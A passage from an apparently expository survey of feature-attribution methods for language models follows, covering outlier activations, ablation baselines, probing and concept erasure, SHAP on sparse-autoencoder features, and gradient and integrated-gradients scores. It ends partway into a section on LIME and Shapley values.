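The same trick works on much of a transformer. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the argument for a feed-forward block $F(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x)$, where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. Replace $x$ with $Qx$, $W_{\text{in}}$ with $W_{\text{in}}Q^\top$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ with $QW_{\text{out}}$. The block then computes

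$$QW_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}Q^\top Qx) = Q\,F(x)$$

The first matrix undoes the rotation before $\sigma$ and the last one restores it. Since the model adds each block's output to its input, and $Qx + QF(x) = Q(x + F(x))$, the rotation carries through every block until the model's final matrix removes it. *QuaRot* (2024) uses this to rotate the hidden vectors of trained language models without changing their output, so that each number can fit into four bits.

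If a researcher rotates a hidden layer's vectors without changing the model's outputs, erasing dimension 31 could give a completely different score than it did before the rotation. Erasing a word would still give the same score, and so would erasing a direction, provided that the researcher rotates the direction along with the vectors.

### What makes some dimensions special

However, some parts of a network do depend on its coordinates, such as the nonlinear function inside a feed-forward block, which usually acts on each number separately. A common choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. It turns $(1, -1)$ into $(1, 0)$, and the weights $(1, 1)$ then give 1. But if we first rotate the vector by 45 degrees to $(0, -\sqrt{2})$, ReLU turns it into $(0, 0)$, and the rotated weights give 0. The units inside the block are therefore fixed parts of the computation, and the effect of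 removing one is well defined. The rotation argument applies to the vectors that pass between blocks.

Even there, normalisation can depend on the choice of axes. Layer normalisation (LayerNorm) subtracts the average of a vector's coordinates from each coordinate, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and bias to each dimension. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning* points out that subtracting the average singles out the direction $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$, so an arbitrary rotation changes the result. Some newer models only divide by the vector's length, which a rotation does not change.

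Training can also favour some coordinates over others, even when the model's architecture does not. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found that the coordinates passing between blocks have special significance in practice, although in theory they should not. They tentatively attribute this to Adam, a popular optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights). They also tested layer normalisation and the rounding of numbers in the computer, and confidently ruled out both as the cause.

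Adam divides each coordinate's update by that coordinate's typical gradient size. On its first step, a gradient of $(1, 0)$ leads to a step proportional to $(1, 0)$. If we rotate the gradient by 45 degrees, it becomes $(0.71, 0.71)$, and Adam's step is proportional to $(1, 1)$, which is 41% longer. Plain gradient descent would take a step of the same length in both cases. According to the LessWrong post *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, if we rotate a network's parameters, train it and then undo the rotation, gradient descent produces the same model as it would without the rotation, but Adam produces a different one.

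*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) predicts that gradient descent and Muon don't depend on the choice of coordinates, while Adam, RMSProp and Lion do. On the paper's test problem, every run of gradient descent and Muon had a lower error than every run of the other three at four of five problem sizes. This shows that the choice of coordinates can affect which solution a network learns, though the test didn't measure importance scores.

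### A few dimensions with very large values

The special coordinates are easy to see in trained transformers. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) looked for dimensions in which LayerNorm's learned scale and bias were both at least three standard deviations from the average in at least half of a model's layers. Two of the 768 dimensions in the base version of BERT, 308 and 381, met this definition.

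The researchers zeroed these dimensions in every layer and measured the model's loss, its average negative log-probability for hidden words.

| Dimensions zeroed in every layer of BERT | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.30 |
| Two random dimensions | 2.31 |
| 381 | 2.44 |
| 308 | 3.32 |
| 308 and 381 | 4.53 |

Erasing the two dimensions separately raises the loss by 0.14 and 1.02, a total of 1.16, while erasing them together raises it by 2.23. Single erasures therefore understate the pair's combined effect, as they do with repeated complaints in a review. In RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, zeroing two outlier dimensions raised the loss from 1.99 to 7.85, and the model filled gaps in ordinary sentences with nonsense.

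The team then fine-tuned BERT (trained it further on particular tasks) and found that, as in the GloVe experiment, the finished models depended heavily on dimensions they could have learned to do without. Zeroing dimensions 308 and 381 after fine-tuning lowered scores by 44.1 points on rating how similar two sentences are, 32.3 on judging grammar and 20.8 on sentiment. Zeroing them before fine-tuning lowered scores by only 1.6, 2.9 and 1.7 points. The tasks also differed in which of the two dimensions mattered more. Zeroing 308 alone lowered scores by 23.4 points on sentence similarity and 2.2 on grammar, while zeroing 381 alone lowered them by 4.4 and 22.2.

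A few months later, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They studied cosine similarity, a standard measure of how alike two vectors are, which is a sum over dimensions:

$$\cos(u, v) = \sum_i \frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

In two late layers of the model XLNet, one dimension accounted for at least 99% of the average similarity between random words. In the final layer, that dimension had an average value of 180, while the others averaged about −0.08. Yet setting it to zero in that layer hardly changed XLNet's predictions. Zeroing the dominant dimensions in GPT-2 also had little effect. In BERT, the mismatch between a dimension's contribution to similarity and its effect on predictions was smaller.

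The two results are compatible, because Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed a dimension in one late layer at a time, while Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed it in every layer. Kovaleva and colleagues also saw little damage to BERT when they zeroed its outliers only in the last layer, and the loss grew as they included earlier layers. In XLNet, zeroing two dimensions in every layer raised the loss from 5.2 to 8.4. A dimension's importance score therefore applies only to the layer or set of layers in which it was measured. The XLNet result also shows that the size of a value doesn't reliably indicate its importance, since a later layer may rescale it or not use it.

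Large values are still common, but their size varies widely. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found values around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and no higher than 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the largest single dimension accounts for about 9% of the variation between hidden vectors on average, with a range from 1% to 17% across models.

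### Replacing a value with zero or with its average

All these experiments erased a dimension by setting it to zero, which is a choice of baseline. Suppose a dimension in a linear model has weight $w_i$, value $x_i$ and average value $\mu_i$. Setting it to zero changes the target by $w_i x_i$, and setting it to its average changes the target by $w_i(x_i - \mu_i)$. If the dimension always has the value 2,000 and its weight is 0.001, its score is 2 for every input with the zero baseline and 0 with the average baseline.

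Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found almost exactly this case in Llama 2. Their "massive activations" are single values at particular tokens, whereas outlier dimensions are large at many tokens. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the massive values occur in dimensions 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The largest was 2,622, compared with a median activation size of 0.2. Setting four such values to zero in one layer cut average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting them to their averages instead kept accuracy at 68.94%.

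Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the comparison on many more models. They measured perplexity, which grows as a model finds text harder to predict. These are some of their results on Wikipedia text:

| Model | Original | Set to zero | Set to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
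| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| Phi-4-14B | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

Substituting averages had almost no effect in any of these models, while the effect of substituting zeros ranged from slight to catastrophic. Owen and colleagues found no clear way to predict which models would collapse.

Mistral needs these values to be large, but doesn't use them to distinguish one text from another. Replacing values with their average is better for explaining why the model classified one review as negative and another as positive, because a constant can't explain a difference. Zeroing values tests whether the model needs them to work at all. It also creates vectors unlike any the later layers have processed before. Kovaleva and colleagues used only zeros, so the 44-point loss in BERT could come partly from removing such a constant.

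Researchers disagree about whether models need these constants. *S2D* (2026) argues that extreme values are mostly a by-product of the optimiser, and cites work in which rotating the coordinates removed the outliers without hurting performance. Sun and colleagues trained GPT-2 with an explicit bias in its attention blocks, and the massive values never developed. However, *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) found that when small models had a separate, protected channel for their answers, the massive values reappeared inside it. Both sides could be partly right. A model may need a constant from somewhere, while the optimiser determines whether that constant is concentrated in one coordinate or spread over many.

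### Information a model holds and information it uses

Another way to score dimensions is to find which of them contain information about a property such as tense. A probe is a small classifier that predicts the property from a model's vectors. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) trains a probe on all the dimensions, ranks them using the probe's weights, and then retrains on only the top few, adding more until the accuracy is close to that of the full probe. A high rank means that a dimension is useful to the probe, but it may not be useful to the model, as the translation study with the lost tenses suggested.

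Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, checked this for rankings of single dimensions in a multilingual version of BERT. They compared three methods. Linear ranks dimensions by the weights of a linear probe. Gaussian adds one dimension at a time, choosing whichever most improves a probe that assumes bell-shaped values. Their own method, Probeless, trains nothing. If $q(z)$ is the average vector of words with the value $z$ (say, past tense), it scores the dimensions by

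$$r = \sum_{z, z'} |q(z) - q(z')|$$

Researchers usually judge a ranking of dimensions by how well a probe performs using only the top ones. Antverg and Belinkov found that the result depends partly on the probe itself. In some cases the Gaussian probe, given dimensions in random or even reversed order, beat the linear probe using the dimensions it ranked highest. The Gaussian probe had a greater tendency to memorise which label went with which word.

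They then changed the vectors inside the model and looked at the words it predicted. Zeroing did very little. They could usually zero about 400 of the 768 dimensions in layer 2 without affecting the output, and beyond that point the model mostly produced common words or punctuation. So they shifted the dimensions instead, from the average for one value towards the average for another:

$$h_i \rightarrow h_i + \alpha_i\,\bigl(q(z')_i - q(z)_i\bigr)$$

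Here $\alpha_i$ is larger for higher-ranked dimensions. The aim was to change only a word's grammatical form, for example to turn "makes" into "made" rather than "prepared". For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting the top 50 Probeless dimensions gave a wrong word 49% of the time, and in 37% of all cases the word was right except for its gender. Zeroing the same 50 dimensions gave a wrong word 1% of the time and never changed only the gender. Zeroing removes some evidence that a word is feminine, which the other dimensions can make up for, while shifting adds evidence that the word is masculine.

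Gaussian gave the best small sets of dimensions for probing but did worst in this test. Probeless did best in most cases, although it was usually behind in probing. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the information a model encodes and the information it uses overlap but are not the same. However, the comparison favours Probeless, which picks the dimensions in which the averages differ most. The intervention moves each dimension in proportion to that difference, so Probeless tends to move the vector furthest. The poor result for Gaussian compared with Linear is better evidence for their conclusion, because neither method has this advantage.

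### Removing a whole direction

If a property lies along a direction, erasing dimensions one at a time is the wrong test. To erase a direction with unit vector $u$, researchers subtract a vector's component along it:

$$h' = h - (u \cdot h)\,u$$

For example, let the property be the sum of two coordinates, so that $u = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. Erasing this direction turns $(3, 1)$ into $(1, -1)$ and makes the sum zero for every other vector too. Erasing only the first coordinate of $(3, 1)$ leaves a sum of 1.

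One direction is often not enough, because a new probe can find the property again in what remains. Amnesic probing, which Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2021, deals with this by repetition:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property.
2. Remove the direction or directions that the probe uses.
3. Train a new probe on the remaining vectors, and repeat until probes do no better than guessing the most common label.
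4. Pass the edited vectors through the rest of the model and measure how its word predictions change.

Removing the same number of random directions serves as a control, since any large edit may do some damage. Antverg and Belinkov cite this work as evidence that a model can encode information without using it to predict words.

LEACE, a 2023 method by Belrose and colleagues, replaces the repeated training with a formula. It rests on a theorem: no linear probe can do better than a constant guess exactly when the average vector is the same for every label. For a property with two labels, let $\delta$ be the difference between the two average vectors, $\mu$ the overall average and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix, which records how the dimensions vary together. The edit is then

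$$h' = h - \delta\,\frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h - \mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}$$

The fraction differs by exactly 1 between the two averages, so the edit reduces their difference from $\delta$ to zero. Of all linear edits that make the averages equal (with a constant shift allowed), LEACE makes the smallest average squared change to the vectors. It also leaves a vector at the overall average unchanged, much as replacing a dimension with its mean does. Plain projection changes such a vector unless it has no component along the direction.

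Both methods remove only what a linear probe can find. Later layers are nonlinear and may still recover the property, so an unchanged output doesn't prove that the model ignores it. A changed output isn't conclusive either, because the removed direction may also encode other information. For example, if past-tense sentences in the data tend to be longer, removing tense may also remove some information about length.

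A more targeted edit can give stronger evidence. Belinkov and Glass describe an experiment in which Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe's errors to correct a model's hidden values as it processed a sentence. The model then got better at matching verbs to singular and plural subjects, which would be unlikely if it did not use the information. The researchers did not report whether the corrections harmed the model in other ways.

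### Scoring learned features

Removing a direction requires someone to name a property first. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large set of directions from the data. This second network rewrites a hidden vector as a sum of features, each with its own direction $d_i$ and a strength $a_i$ that is zero most of the time:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i a_i d_i$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector. Many features activate on inputs that share a recognisable theme, which makes them more appealing units for an importance score than raw dimensions.

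Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested such scores on GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters), using an autoencoder with 32,768 features for layer 7. They trained two probes, one linear and one a small neural network, to predict a film review's sentiment from the features at its last token. The probes reached accuracies of 76.1% and 73.5%, respectively. They then scored the features with SHAP, which divides a prediction's difference from a baseline among the inputs, and with two gradient methods.

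To measure each feature's real effect, they strengthened one feature at a time, converted the features back into a hidden vector and let GPT-2 continue from it. They then measured the change in the logit for "wonderful" minus the logit for "awful". They compared the scores with these effects by rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and about 0 when they are unrelated. The results below cover 116 features.

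| Scores compared with steering effects | Feature changed at last token | Feature changed at every token |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear probe: size of effect | 0.256 | 0.241 |
| SHAP, network probe: size of effect | 0.279 | 0.210 (not significant) |
| SHAP, linear probe: direction of effect | −0.054 (not significant) | 0.034 (not significant) |
| Weights of the linear probe: direction of effect | 0.410 | 0.356 |

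SHAP weakly predicted which features would have large effects, but did not predict whether they would make GPT-2 more positive or more negative. The scoring methods agreed with each other much more than with the measured effects, with correlations between methods ranging from 0.42 to 0.80 for the network probe. Agreement between methods is therefore poor evidence that they have found what the model uses.

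Part of the gap arises because the scores describe features at the last token, while the main intervention changed them at every token. When Xie and Al-Moubayed changed the features only at the last token, SHAP's correlation for the network probe rose from 0.210 to 0.279. Most of the gap remains unexplained.

A larger mismatch is that the scores explain the probes, while the interventions measure GPT-2. SHAP's values describe exactly how the linear probe reaches its answer, yet they fail to predict the direction of GPT-2's response. This is probably because a probe can find sentiment in features that GPT-2 does not use to choose between "wonderful" and "awful". The low correlations are therefore more a reason to be cautious about using a probe as a stand-in for the model than evidence that SHAP explains the probe badly.

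The SHAP scores in the table also lose information because they are averages over 2,000 reviews. In a separate test on 100 sentences, the researchers zeroed features that were active in each sentence and compared the effects with SHAP scores for that sentence alone. For the linear probe, these single-sentence scores had a correlation of 0.144 with the direction of the effect, compared with −0.311 for the averaged scores. The single-sentence scores predicted the size of the effect no better than the averaged scores.

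Finally, Xie and Al-Moubayed edited sentences so that they knew where a change in sentiment came from. When they added a phrase such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral sentence, SHAP ranked a feature that had changed above one that had not 79% of the time. When they deleted the only sentiment word from a sentence, the figure was 52%, close to chance. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. The position of the edit may also matter, because the added phrase always came at the end, next to the token whose features the method scored, while the deleted word could be anywhere in the sentence.

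## Gradient scores, from single dimensions to whole words

Erasing the dimensions of a 768-dimensional vector one at a time takes 768 runs of the model. Calculus offers a cheaper estimate, which needs only one backward pass. The gradient of the target $F$ with respect to a word vector $e$ is a list with one number per dimension:

$$g = \left(\frac{\partial F}{\partial e_1}, \dots, \frac{\partial F}{\partial e_d}\right)$$

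Each number is the rate at which the target changes when its dimension changes and everything else stays the same. If the third number is 0.6, raising dimension 3 by 0.01 raises the target by about 0.006.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, borrowed this method from image recognition. (Two of the four authors also wrote the word-erasure study that tested "masterpiece".) They treat the score $S_c$ of the correct class as if it were a linear function of the word vectors:

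$$S_c(e) \approx w^\top e + b, \qquad w = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial e}$$

The importance of a dimension, called its saliency, is the absolute value of its entry in $w$. A linear model would have the same $w$ for every input, but in a neural network $w$ describes the model only near one input.

Researchers trained an RNN, an LSTM and a Bi-LSTM on movie-review sentences, using 60-dimensional word vectors. They plotted the gradient scores for each sentence as a grid, with a row for each word and a column for each dimension. For "I hate the movie", the row for "hate" stood out in all three networks, most sharply in the Bi-LSTM. It still stood out in a longer version of the sentence that mentioned last night, although the RNN's grid also had high values for words unrelated to sentiment.

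The method failed on "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". In the RNN's grid, all the high values were in the second clause. The RNN correctly labelled the whole sentence very negative. When the researchers gave it only the second clause, it labelled that clause positive with high confidence. The negative label must therefore have come from the first clause, where the gradient was close to zero. Li, Chen and colleagues conclude that first derivatives may be too rough for highly nonlinear models.

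### Turning a vector into a word score

A grid of 60 columns is hard to read, so most researchers reduce each word's row to one number. The method they choose can completely change the result. Suppose a word has the two-dimensional vector $(1, 1)$ and the gradient $(0.6, -0.6)$.

| Word score | Calculation | Result | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 norm | $0.6 + 0.6$ | 1.2 | The largest effect if each dimension can move by one small unit |
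| L2 norm | $\sqrt{0.6^2 + 0.6^2}$ | 0.85 | The largest effect of moving the vector by one small unit in any direction |
| Mean | $(0.6 - 0.6)/2$ | 0 | The effect of raising all dimensions equally, divided by their number |
| Dot product with the word vector | $0.6 \times 1 - 0.6 \times 1$ | 0 | The loss from shrinking the vector to zero |

*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) proves what the L2 norm of the gradient measures. If a nudge $\delta$ has length at most $\varepsilon$, its first-order effect $g \cdot \delta$ is largest when $\delta$ points along the gradient $g$, and that maximum is $\varepsilon \lVert g \rVert_2$. A high L2 norm therefore shows that some small change to the vector would move the target, but there may be no word in that direction, so a writer may have no way to make the change.

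The dot product is better known as gradient times input. Sundararajan and colleagues trace it to linear models, in which people multiply each coefficient by the value of its feature. In the example, shrinking the first coordinate to zero lowers the target by 0.6 and shrinking the second raises it by 0.6. Shrinking both leaves the target unchanged, so the score of 0 is correct for that change. But the score doesn't show that the word has no effect on the target, because moving the vector from $(1, 1)$ to $(1.1, 0.9)$ would raise the target by 0.12.

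The L1 norm and the mean also depend on the choice of coordinates. If we rotate both vectors clockwise by 45 degrees and adjust the model so that its outputs stay the same, the gradient becomes $(0, -0.85)$ and the word vector $(1.41, 0)$. The L1 norm drops from 1.2 to 0.85 and the mean from 0 to −0.42. The L2 norm and the dot product do not change.

Norms are unsigned, so they can rank words by sensitivity but can't distinguish a word that supports a label from one that opposes it. Signed scores can make that distinction, but a signed score of zero may hide large effects that cancel out. Signed scores are also easier to combine. In *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) explain BERTAgent, a model that rates how strongly a text expresses the pursuit of goals. BERTAgent splits "unmotivated" into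 three tokens, and the researchers add the three scores. For display, they set a word's score to zero if its sign conflicts with the rating of the whole text. This makes the heat map easier to read but hides the words that pushed the rating the other way.

### When the gradient is zero

None of these reductions helps if the gradient itself is zero, as it was for "awful" in the restaurant review. With a single input, that classifier is

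$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x)$$

Going from $x = 0$ to $x = 2$ raises the target from 0 to 1, but the gradient at $x = 2$ is 0, and so is gradient times input. This is called saturation, and it may explain the RNN's grid. If "hate" had already pushed the score close to its limit, a small change in the word would have had little effect.

The slope at $x = 2$ misses the increase because it happened between 0 and 1. Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, adds up the slopes on the whole way from the baseline to the input:

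$$f(2) - f(0) = \int_0^2 f'(x)\,dx = \int_0^1 1\,dx + \int_1^2 0\,dx = 1$$

With many dimensions, the method moves them all together along the straight line $x' + \alpha(x - x')$, where $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. By the chain rule, the target changes along this line at the rate

$$\frac{dF}{d\alpha} = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}$$

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives $F(x) - F(x')$. The right side becomes a sum with one term for each dimension, and that term is the dimension's score:

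$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The scores satisfy completeness by construction. A word's score is the sum of its dimension scores. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that completeness gives meaning to a score's size and sign, so a word with a score of −0.3 accounts for a drop of 0.3 in the target. Taking the L2 norm of the dimension scores instead, as Liu and colleagues do in one example, does not preserve completeness.

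Integrated gradients also credits both complaints in the review of the awful soup and dreadful bread. The total evidence grows from 0 to 4 along the line, but the target rises only over the first quarter, so each complaint scores $2 \times 1/4 = 0.5$.

Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they need. "How many" counted towards a numerical answer, as expected, but the name "charles" counted towards a yes-or-no answer. This looks like a shortcut, which a developer could check by changing the name and running the question again.

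### The number of steps and the choice of path

A computer approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at $m$ points along the line:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

With one step and a baseline of zero, this is gradient times input. For the function $f$ at $x = 2$, one step gives 0, five steps give 0.8 and 25 steps give 0.96. By completeness, the scores should sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, which provides a check on the error. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of that difference, though they used up to 1,000 for a translation model.

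More steps improve the sum more than they improve the ranking. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, raised the number of steps from 50 to 250 for a BERT sentiment classifier, and the average error in the sum fell from 0.304 to 0.055. Comprehensiveness, here the drop in the predicted label's probability after removing the top 20% of words, rose only from 0.345 to 0.352. A small error therefore shows that the sum is accurate, but the way it is divided among the words can still be misleading. The impossibility theorems discussed later make this gap precise.

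How the total score is divided among the inputs depends on the path. Let $F = \min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of $(0, 0)$ and an input of $(1, 3)$. On the straight line, $x_1$ is always the smaller value, so it receives the whole score of 1. If we raise $x_1$ first and then $x_2$, $F$ changes only while $x_2$ rises, so $x_2$ receives the whole score. Both divisions satisfy completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal scores to inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values. Averages over several paths can also have this property, as Shapley values do. Sarpong and Commey therefore want studies to report the path and the baseline along with the scores.

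*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) describes a ReLU unit that stays off from baseline to input, so the whole path is flat and every integrated gradient is zero. The paper treats this as a failure, but the target is the same at both ends, so there is no difference to divide among the scores. The example is better evidence that the baseline can be uninformative. The paper's alternative uses second derivatives, which measure how the gradient changes. They may help where a curve is nearly flat, but they are also zero where it is exactly flat.

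Researchers also apply integrated gradients to units inside a network, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) lists several non-equivalent versions. Conductance moves the input along the line and counts only the part of the gradient that flows through the unit. Another version multiplies the average gradient at the unit by the unit's total change, which the paper describes as a mistake because the unit may change at different rates along the line. Suppose the input rises from 0 to 1, the unit is $y = x^2$ and the target is $y^2$. Conductance gives the correct total of 1, while the second version gives 2/3. A third version interpolates the unit's own value instead of the input.

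### Points that are not words

Images can fade gradually to black, but the vector halfway between "awful" and a baseline usually doesn't correspond to any word. A model was never trained on such vectors, so its gradients there may reveal little about how it processes sentences.

*Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (Sanyal and Ren, 2021) replaces the straight line with a path that stays near real words. Starting from the original word, the method picks a nearby word as an anchor and adjusts any of its dimensions that fall outside the range between the original word and the baseline. It then repeats these steps from the anchor, and the path ends at the baseline. On movie-review sentences with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, the average distance from a point on the path to the nearest word fell from 0.344 to 0.229, and comprehensiveness rose from 0.248 to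 0.310.

By their count, the method beat plain integrated gradients in eight of nine model-dataset combinations, although the gains for RoBERTa were small. Most of the benefit may come from using real words, however they are chosen. In one removal test on longer film reviews, anchors drawn at random from the entire vocabulary achieved about 90% of the best search's improvement.

Enguehard instead objects that integrated gradients moves all the words at once, so the intermediate points form sentences with no clear meaning. Sequential integrated gradients moves one word at a time from the baseline to its real vector and leaves the rest of the sentence intact. Enguehard also compared two baselines, the mask token and the padding token, which fills unused positions. The table gives comprehensiveness scores on movie-review sentences; higher scores are better.

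| Method and baseline | DistilBERT | RoBERTa | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, padding | 0.251 | 0.227 | 0.235 |
| Integrated gradients, mask | 0.445 | 0.405 | 0.345 |
| Discretized, padding | 0.310 | 0.249 | 0.292 |
| Discretized, mask | 0.384 | 0.263 | 0.287 |
| Sequential, padding | 0.466 | 0.398 | 0.393 |
| Sequential, mask | 0.473 | 0.440 | 0.392 |

Changing the baseline improved plain integrated gradients far more than Sanyal and Ren's change of path did. With the mask token as the baseline, the straight line did better than the path near real words. The test was probably the same in both runs, because gradient times input, which uses no baseline, scored 0.112 for DistilBERT each time.

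The sequential method did best in every column, but its word scores don't need an integral. By completeness, the scores for one word's dimensions sum to

$$F(x) - F(x \text{ with that word masked})$$

which is leave-one-out with a mask token. Enguehard then divides all the scores in a sentence by one common number, so the ranking is also that of leave-one-out. Enguehard's comparison does not include leave-one-out, so the results are better evidence for masking words than for the new path. The sequential method also inherits the weakness of leave-one-out with redundant words.

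*Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (Sinha Roy and Kundu, 2024) spaces points evenly along the straight line and picks a real word near each one. On movie-review sentences with DistilBERT, its comprehensiveness was 0.389, compared with 0.248 for plain integrated gradients. However, it used the mask token, while the methods it was compared with used padding. Plain integrated gradients with a mask reached 0.445 in Enguehard's test, so the new path may have contributed nothing. The new method's median error in the sum was also about 25%, well above Sundararajan and colleagues' target of 5%.

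### Baselines for text

There are reasonable arguments for several baselines. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the zero vector by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so the limiting case of an unimportant word is a vector of zero length. Enguehard objects that a padding vector, which may itself be all zeros, could happen to lie close to a real word. A model has learned to treat the mask token as a stand-in for any word, so the token should ideally be about equally close to all of them. An unknown-word token is a less obvious choice, because a model may have learned to treat it as a rare word or a name. None of the comparisons here includes it.

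Scores are easier to read when the target is near zero at the baseline, because they then add up to nearly the whole output. Sinha Roy and Kundu found that 50 mask tokens gave an output of 0.08, and 50 padding tokens gave 0.69. A single mask token gave 1.36 and a single padding token 1.40, so the mask was far from neutral in very short texts.

Aghababaei and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about the mask for BERTAgent. They compared zero, mask, padding and average vectors on four collections of text, using 300 steps. The mask did worst in removal tests on all four, although the differences were small, and they chose zero. BERTAgent is built on RoBERTa, one of the models for which Enguehard found a large advantage for the mask. The task may matter, since BERTAgent gives a graded rating and Enguehard's classifiers choose between two labels. Aghababaei and colleagues also found that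 the sequential method took ten times as long as plain integrated gradients and improved only comprehensiveness, for texts of up to about ten tokens. Removal tests cannot settle which baseline is right, because they also depend on a choice of how to make words absent. Planted cues, discussed later, allow a more direct check.

Most models that write text have no mask token, and using a zero baseline with them can cause serious problems. Liu and colleagues tested six models from the LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma families on two tasks, predicting the last word of a passage and translating German into English. They replaced the top-ranked tokens with zero vectors and measured how much the log-probability of the correct next token fell. Gradient times input clearly did better than integrated gradients in six of the twelve combinations of model and task, and the two practically tied in five. Integrated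 gradients did better only with Gemma-3 4B on translation, even though the test used the same zero vectors as its baseline.

Liu and colleagues looked at the gradients along the path to find out why. Near the zero baseline, the gradients were large and fell almost entirely on the first few tokens, regardless of which tokens they were. The researchers connect this to attention sinks, the tendency of language models to attend heavily to the start of a text. Further along the path, function words such as "and" often scored highest. These distortions hid the word "Columbia", which the plain gradient had indicated as the reason for the prediction "liberal". The researchers used only 20 steps, though, so numerical error may account for part of the poor result.

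*GrAInS* (2025), which uses gradient scores to find tokens for steering language models and vision-language models, did not find this pattern. It compared plain gradients, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many copies of the input with random noise added. Integrated gradients was the most reliable of the three.

Another approach is to include the baseline in the model's training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes Steerling-8B, which learns to restore text with some of its tokens masked, so that a mask comes to mean "no information at this position". Training therefore covers the baseline endpoint of the path, but not the points between a mask and a word, because the training inputs contain only whole masks and whole words.

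### Logits, probabilities and whole distributions

A probability saturates even when the logits behind it do not. For a classifier with two labels, let $p$ be the probability of "negative" and $z_n$ and $z_p$ the logits of "negative" and "positive". Then

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial e} = p(1-p)\,\frac{\partial (z_n - z_p)}{\partial e}$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.0475 when $p$ is 0.95 and about 0.001 when $p$ is 0.999. With the log-probability as the target, the factor is $1-p$, which also shrinks as the model becomes more confident. Within one sentence the factor is the same for every word, so plain gradients rank the words the same way whether the target is the probability, the log-probability or the difference between the logits. But scores from different sentences or models are not comparable. Li, Chen and colleagues define saliency with the class score but plot the gradient of the loss,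 so some of the contrast between their three networks may reflect confidence. With integrated gradients the factor also varies along the path, so the choice of target can change even the ranking.

The logit of a single class avoids this ceiling but misses any effect on the other classes. When a model writes text, several next words may be equally good, so explaining the logit of just one is somewhat arbitrary. Liu and colleagues therefore propose scores for the whole distribution of next tokens. The total change in this distribution has a minimum of zero at the original input, so its gradient there is zero for every token. Their Fisher Scope instead finds the direction in which a small shift of the final hidden vector changes the distribution most. A token's score is the L2 norm of the gradient of the vector's position along that direction. Temperature Scope does the same for the vector's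 length, which controls the model's confidence.

In ten of the twelve combinations, the better of the two scores significantly outperformed both gradient times input and integrated gradients, even though the test measures the probability of the correct next token and neither of the two scores uses that token. The gains were mostly modest. On the last-word task with LLaMA-3.2 3B, removing the tokens that Fisher Scope ranked highest gave a result of −1.17, compared with −1.12 for gradient times input (more negative is better). Because the two scores are norms, they also can't show whether a token made the predicted word more or less likely.

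## LIME and Shapley values, which score words from many partial inputs

Unlike leave-one-out, LIME and Shapley values test each word in many partial versions of a text, each with different words missing, and combine the results into one score per word. The phrase "not good" is short enough to try every version. Suppose a sentiment model gives these targets, with positive numbers for praise:

| Words shown | Target |
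|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| "good" | 0.8 |
| "not" | −0.3 |
| "not good" | −0.6 |

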